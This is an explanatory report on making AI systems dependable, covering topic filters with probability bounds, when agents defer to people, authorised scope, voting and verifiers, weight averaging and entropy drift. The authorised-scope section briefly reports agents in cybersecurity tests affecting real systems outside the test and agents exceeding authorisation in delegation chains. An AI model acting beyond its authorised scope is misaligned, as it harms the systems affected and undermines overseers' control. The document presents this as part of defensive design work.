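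2. The software compares the probability that the main model gave the reply with the probability that the guide gives it.
3. If the first is no more than a set multiple of the second, the user gets the reply. The multiple is larger for longer replies.
4. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to a set number of times, and then the system declines to answer.

Suppose the main model gives each token of a 20-token reply a probability of 0.1, and the software accepts a reply only if it is at most four times as likely per token under the main model as under the guide. If the reply is on the permitted subject, the guide might give each token a probability of 0.05, so the ratio is 2 and the software accepts it. If the reply is off-topic, the guide might give each token 0.01, so the ratio is 10 and the software rejects it.

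A request worded to make the main model more likely to give the off-topic reply can't get around the bound, because a higher probability only increases the ratio. The system can send the reply only when the main model's probability of giving it is at most (4 × 0.01)^20, or about one in 10^28. The bound rises in proportion to the number of tries. The bound holds for every possible message, whereas ordinary safety tests cover only the messages someone thought to try.

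Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With the filter set to refuse 10% of valid answers, the bound was below one in ten billion for 95% of the off-topic texts in each test. A stronger guarantee meant refusing more valid answers. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when the researchers required a bound of one in 100,000 for every off-topic text in their test set. With a bound of one in ten billion, it fell to 47.7%, about a third fewer correct answers than without the filter.

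The filter was much better at recognising off-topic text than these losses suggest. At its most accurate setting on the medical test, it rejected 99% of off-topic texts and only 1% of valid ones. Most of the valid answers lost at the strict settings were lost to obtain a stronger proof, so a company that needed only a good filter could keep them.

The bound applies to each off-topic reply separately, not to the chance of getting any off-topic reply. Ten billion off-topic replies could each have a probability of one in ten billion, and the model would then be certain to give one of them. Emde and colleagues checked the bound on a sample of off-topic texts, since nobody can list them all.

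The guide also makes mistakes because it doesn't take the user's message into account. If a tax chatbot is asked how often a report is due, "once a year" is a fine answer, but the filter might also accept it when the question is how often to shower. The guide also can't reliably tell good medical advice from bad advice in similar words. The method limits what a model talks about, and a company needs other checks on whether the model's answers are correct.

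### Asking for help

An agent can defer, or pass the decision to a person, instead of taking a risk or refusing. Suppose a correct decision scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 points and deferring scores zero. Acting then has a higher expected score than deferring only if the agent is more than 80% likely to be right. If a mistake loses 999 points, the threshold is 99.9%. How readily an agent should defer therefore depends on the action. It could reasonably send a routine apology without asking, but ask before closing an account.

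A threshold works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests a basic form of this ability by removing information that an agent needs for a task and giving it a tool for asking a person questions. With complete information, the models succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75% to 89% of tasks. When they had to judge when to ask, the success rate fell to 4% to 24%.

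The agents could have often asked useful questions despite the drop, because the researchers designed the tasks so that an agent succeeds only if it obtains every missing piece of information. Suppose a task hides four facts and an agent asks about each one half the time. It would get all four in 6% of attempts, and would succeed at least once in three attempts 18% of the time. Still, asking some of the necessary questions is of little use if missing one makes the agent fail the task.

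An agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, so the benchmark also reports Ask-F1, which combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of missing information that the agent asked about. If a task is missing four facts, an agent that asks 50 questions to find them all would score only 0.15. An agent that asks two good questions and misses the other two facts would score 0.67, though it would fail the task.

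No model did well on both parts of the score, and model families failed in different ways. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved the judgement of a 32-billion-parameter model, which suggests the weakness comes at least partly from what developers reward. If training gives credit only for finished tasks and never offers a chance to ask, it doesn't teach a model when asking would help.

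Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and defers. This is sensible because many tests score a justified question as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. But evaluators would have to check that each deferral was justified. Otherwise an agent that passed every request to a person would look perfectly reliable, just as an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score.

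### Authorised scope

Some actions are too dangerous to let the agent decide when to ask for confirmation. A company can instead set an authorised scope, which lists what the agent may do, and enforce it in the software that carries out the agent's actions. Pan and colleagues recommend writing this list as carefully as instructions for a junior operator. The list should name the permitted tools and targets, the forbidden actions, the conditions for stopping and the actions that need a person's confirmation. They also recommend giving the agent no more access than an untrusted program would get, and having separate software check each action against rules the agent can't waive.

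A model's training is not a dependable substitute for these checks. Pan and colleagues accept that training can encourage an agent to respect its limits, but argue that a company shouldn't treat the agent itself as the control. They point to recent cybersecurity tests in which agents affected real systems outside the test, though safeguards were weaker than usual or switched off.

Scope is harder to enforce when agents delegate work to one another. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xu and others in which some systems exceeded their authorisation more often as they passed work down longer chains of agents, even when they completed more tasks. Measuring only completed tasks would miss this problem.

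A fixed list also can't prevent bad decisions about the actions it allows. A support agent that may grant refunds of up to $50 can still grant 1,000 wrong ones and cost the shop $50,000. A daily limit of $500 on all refunds would cap the loss at $500 a day, but on a day with many valid claims the agent would have to pass the rest to a person.

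## Can a model be both consistent and adaptable?

A model can treat identical requests alike and still adapt when the request or the situation changes. For example, a support agent that always reads and follows the shop's current refund rule would make consistent decisions, and would apply a new rule from the day the shop adopted it.

Consistency and adaptability conflict when a model can learn whether an action works only by taking it. In Robbins's problem, nobody can find the better coin without tossing both, and a shop that tries a new reply on real customers has to treat some of them differently. But many tasks let a model explore before it commits. For example, an agent can draft five decisions about a refund and send the customer only one.

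### Voting on several attempts

The simplest way to explore privately is to sample several answers and return the most common one, a method known as self-consistency or majority voting. If attempts are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a vote among five is right 84% of the time and a vote among 25 is right 98%. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time and the wrong attempts all give the same answer, voting lowers accuracy to 32% with five attempts and 15% with 25.

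Voting makes the model more consistent in both cases because it favours the answer the model already gives most often. With five votes, the consistency score (2p − 1)² rises from 0.16 to 0.45 for the model that is usually right, and from 0.04 to 0.13 for the one that is usually wrong.

The damage depends on how often the wrong attempts agree. If they were all different, the right answer would need only two of the five votes to win, and the model with 40% accuracy would give it at least two votes 66% of the time.

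Hägele and colleagues tested a related method that averages the probabilities from several attempts instead of counting votes. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the earlier example, a model chooses the right option 60% of the time and one wrong option 40% of the time, so its bias² is 0.32 and its variance is 0.48. Averaging eight attempts would cut the variance to 0.06 and the total error from 0.80 to 0.38, but no amount of averaging could bring the error below 0.32.

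The researchers note that this is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't reset the situation between attempts. For example, a support agent can use voting to decide whether to pay a refund, but it can't pay several refunds and then choose the one with the best result.

### When wrong answers agree

Written reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning, sampling eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. On MATH500, two wrong answers from the larger model to the same problem matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning for both models on all five tests. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems that a model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at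 least twice without.

But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which a vote was likely to fail, those where fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH500, a vote among eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and a perfect score for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Voting among a model's answers can raise its average accuracy while lowering its chance of being right on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared single answers with votes among 64 answers on 198 graduate-level science questions. With voting, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, but its chance of a right answer fell on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but its chance fell on 65.7%. The averages can still rise because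 many of the losses are small. A question that a model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one that it gets right 60% of the time can gain 40. Both models are small and older, and they score not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so voting should hurt stronger models on fewer questions.

Ideally, a system would vote only on questions where voting helps, but those questions are hard to identify. On the questions where Qwen's attempts agreed most, its most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't help much either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

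*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) measures the effect of shared errors by the number of effective votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. The researchers tried to reduce the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards from the goal, and concluded that this doesn't work.

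Combining different models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote probably did worse partly because it counted weak and strong models equally.

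### Choosing with a verifier

A verifier checks each attempt instead of counting how many give the same answer, so it can pick a right answer that appears in only one attempt. The verifier may be another language model or a program that runs tests.

Verifiers are especially useful when a question has several right answers, because the right answers split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) studied problems about cause and effect in which more than one set of variables can be correct, and used a program as the verifier to check each proposed set. For models tuned with SFT or RL, voting stopped improving after 16 samples, while the verifier kept finding more right answers up to 32 samples.

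Trained verifiers also help when most attempts at a problem are wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that on the number game Countdown, the rate of wrong selections was 24.7% with voting and 3.1% with a trained verifier. On problems where most attempts were right, voting was almost perfect and the verifier brought no improvement.

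Finding a right answer and recognising it are separate abilities. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the language model Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task in two sets of command-line tasks, and other models tried to pick a successful attempt. The large model GLM-5.2 closed 53% of the gap between random and perfect choice on the first set and 65% on the second. Small models closed 28% to 31% on the first set and 41% to 45% on the second.

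A verifier that performs better than chance can still make results worse. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested one on planning tasks. In 181 cases, the most common plan was wrong but a correct plan was among the top three. The verifier picked the correct plan in 90 of these, compared with 66 expected by chance. But across all the cases with competing plans, it overturned the most common plan in 175 where that plan was correct.

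This happens because the majority is usually right, which leaves the verifier more right decisions to overturn than wrong ones to fix. Suppose the majority is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. A verifier that fixes 35% of the wrong decisions and overturns 10% of the right ones would fix 70 mistakes and make 80 new ones.

Asking the verifier to check again doesn't necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated checks of one answer aren't independent, so a majority vote amplifies the verifier's more likely verdict. If a verifier accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of five checks would accept it 68% of the time.

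In tests on questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that verification was worthwhile only when voting still left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the original model and from a different model family. Even then, having the verifier answer the question directly was sometimes more efficient and more accurate.

### Averaging the weights of two models

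Voting and verification use extra computing on every request. Another approach changes the model once, by mixing the weights of the original and tuned versions. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the tuned ones, the new weights are

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced this method, called WiSE-FT, for image models. It improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images without lowering accuracy on familiar ones. An equal mix (α = 0.5) scored within 0.4 percentage points of the best α on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and five shifted versions of it.

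An average of the original and tuned models can be more accurate than either if they err in opposite directions. Suppose a feature of the input should have a weight of 1, but the original model gives it 0.7 and the tuned model gives it 1.2. The average, 0.95, is closer to 1 than either. If tuning has damaged a feature that the tuning data never tested, averaging undoes half the damage.

Mixing works only if the networks between the two versions also perform well. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that this is more likely when both versions share a pretrained starting point, as they do in WiSE-FT.

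Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, applied the method to SFT on maths problems. As training went on, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k peaked early and then fell. Averaging the weights of a late version with those of the version after one pass through the data produced a model with a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one.

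They explain this by how evenly a model's success is spread over problems. The table shows an invented example with two problems.

| Model | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Late version | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Averaged weights | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

The late version has a higher average success rate but rarely solves the second problem. In the experiments, averaging the weights raised the average success rate and made success more even across problems. Raising the sampling temperature also made success more even, but it lowered the average.

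The averaged model was also a better starting point for RL and needed less data to improve. Dang and colleagues prove, for a simple bandit problem with several equally good options, that RL without a KL penalty ends up choosing only one of them. Even with a penalty, the final policy can't be more varied than the one RL started from, so RL doesn't restore variety that SFT removed.

It is less clear how well weight averaging works for today's leading language models. Most of the experiments used models with 0.5 or 2 billion parameters, and the largest had 7 billion. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports encouraging results for a model that matches images with text. The model was tuned to recognise 200 kinds of bird, and its weights were then averaged with the original ones. On one measure, accuracy on those birds went from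 91.1% to 91.5%, and accuracy on a separate set of birds recovered from 71.6% to 82.3%. Neither study shows what happens after the long RL runs that now produce reasoning models, and those runs may move the weights too far for averaging to work. The method also requires both sets of weights, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

### Why long texts drift

A model's choices tend to become more random as it writes a long text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examines whether larger models avoid this drift, and whether it can be prevented without losing variety.

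A model is entropy calibrated if its log loss equals its entropy. Log loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of text written by people, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Entropy is the same average over text the model writes itself. If the entropy is too high, the model's text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive.

In tests of base models with up to 72 billion parameters on encyclopedia articles, stories and programs, log loss stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a text, but entropy kept rising. Models train on text written by people but have to continue from their own output, so a small mistake makes the next one more likely.

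Larger models had almost the same problem with articles and stories. The gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so making a model ten times as large would shrink the gap by only 11%. For programs, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would halve the gap. The gap shrank faster with size in newer model families than in older ones, with exponents of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code.

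A simple theory predicts this difference. Suppose a model goes off track whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^a, the chance of producing such a token shrinks as m^(1/a − 1), where m is the number of training examples. For the programs, a was 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut the chance by more than half. For ordinary text, a is close to 1 and more data barely helps, because larger datasets keep adding new rare tokens. The theory assumes that tokens are drawn independently, which isn't true of real models, and three datasets are too few to confirm it.

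Lowering the temperature or otherwise avoiding unlikely tokens reduces the drift but raises log loss, which Cao and colleagues treat as a loss of diversity. Suppose staff apologise in 90% of their replies about late parcels and ask a question in the other 10%, and the model does the same. Its entropy and log loss are both 0.33 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the model apologise 98.8% of the time. Entropy falls to 0.07 nats, but log loss rises to 0.45 because the model now gives questions too little probability. In the experiments, instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

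The paper proves that the price is avoidable in principle. Its method adjusts each possible next token according to how much entropy the rest of the text would have if the model chose it. The new probability is proportional to

exp((1 + c) ln p − cF),

where p is the token's original probability, F is the predicted entropy of everything after it, and c sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, but one leads to text with an entropy of 10 nats and the other to text with 12. A lower temperature would leave them equally likely. With c = 0.5, the method gives the first a probability of 0.73 and the second 0.27. It can therefore steer away from tokens that send the text off track and keep unusual ones that don't.

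If the predictions of F are accurate enough, the theorem guarantees that entropy will closely match log loss and that log loss won't rise. But the method needs a separate predictor for every position and every possible token, and the researchers call it impractical. The proof also concerns how well a model covers the range of text people write, and doesn't show that the model would notice a changed rule in a familiar problem.

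### Learning new tasks later

A model may also need to adapt through further training. Han and colleagues' study of weight decay suggests that this is difficult partly because of how developers choose pretraining settings. The usual weight decay is 0.1, but most of the study's models performed best after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks when it was set to 1.0. For a model trained on seven times as much text for its size, the best value was 0.3, and the loss at the end of pretraining was only slightly worse than at the default (2.621 against 2.609).

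Higher weight decay improved several measures, including pass@16, the accuracy of a vote among 16 answers, and the share of correct answers on questions the model solved at least once. The models could therefore solve a wider range of problems and solved them more dependably.

The researchers suggest that weight decay leaves information in a form that is easier for later training to use. It also reduced overfitting to the pretraining text, which may mean that the models retained less of that text. The study shows that developers can make a model easier to teach, but the researchers didn't test how much the models forgot during fine-tuning. They leave the tradeoff between stability and plasticity to future work.

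### Is variation a defect or a resource?

Thinking Machines Lab treats different answers to identical requests as a bug. The strongest argument for this view is that variation from rounding contains no useful information. An answer that changes because the server is busy is not a form of exploration. Removing rounding differences lets developers tell whether an update to their program changed an answer, and it prevents the disruption these differences can cause in reinforcement learning.

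Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference discards much of what a model can do. A single answer at temperature zero reveals almost nothing about the other answers the model might give. A model that usually reaches the right answer when it samples may still miss it when it always takes the most likely next token. Safety tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous reply in 1% of samples, a single answer at temperature zero will probably not reveal it, while 100 random samples have a 63% chance of including at least one.

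In one of the paper's experiments, models classified reviews and comments by sentiment and sarcasm. For most models, a vote among 16 samples was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than a single answer at a temperature of zero. The improvement required variation, since a vote among 16 identical answers would gain nothing. But the experiment doesn't show that one random answer is better than one deterministic answer, which is the choice a company faces if it can afford only one attempt. The vote also gives users a steadier result than a single sample would. The figures need confirmation, because the paper labels its graph of accuracy against the number of samples a placeholder.

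Separating rounding from sampling resolves much of the dispute. If the arithmetic no longer depends on other users' requests, the same prompt and random seed will produce the same text at any temperature, and a new seed will produce a fresh sample. A developer can remove the rounding differences and keep all the useful variation. Joshi and colleagues define strict determinism as excluding sampling, which exaggerates the difference between the two positions. They also accept that exact repetition is necessary for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't changed old behaviour, and for some kinds of RL.

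The two sides also have different tasks in mind, and these need different kinds of stability.

| Task | What should stay the same | What can usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a software update changed a model | Every token, for a given seed | Nothing |
| Deciding a refund request | The decision | Wording, and drafts the customer never sees |
| Solving a maths problem | The final answer | The methods the model tries |
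| Suggesting names for a shop | The quality of the names | The names |
| Testing for dangerous replies | The measured rate of such replies | The samples and the wording of requests |

They still disagree about what the default should be. Joshi and colleagues think most users need only stable meanings and success rates, and that exact repetition is a special mode for developers because it slows the software. But for a company that answers to a regulator or a court, being able to reproduce the exact text a customer received may justify slower service, even if the model wrote that text at a high temperature.
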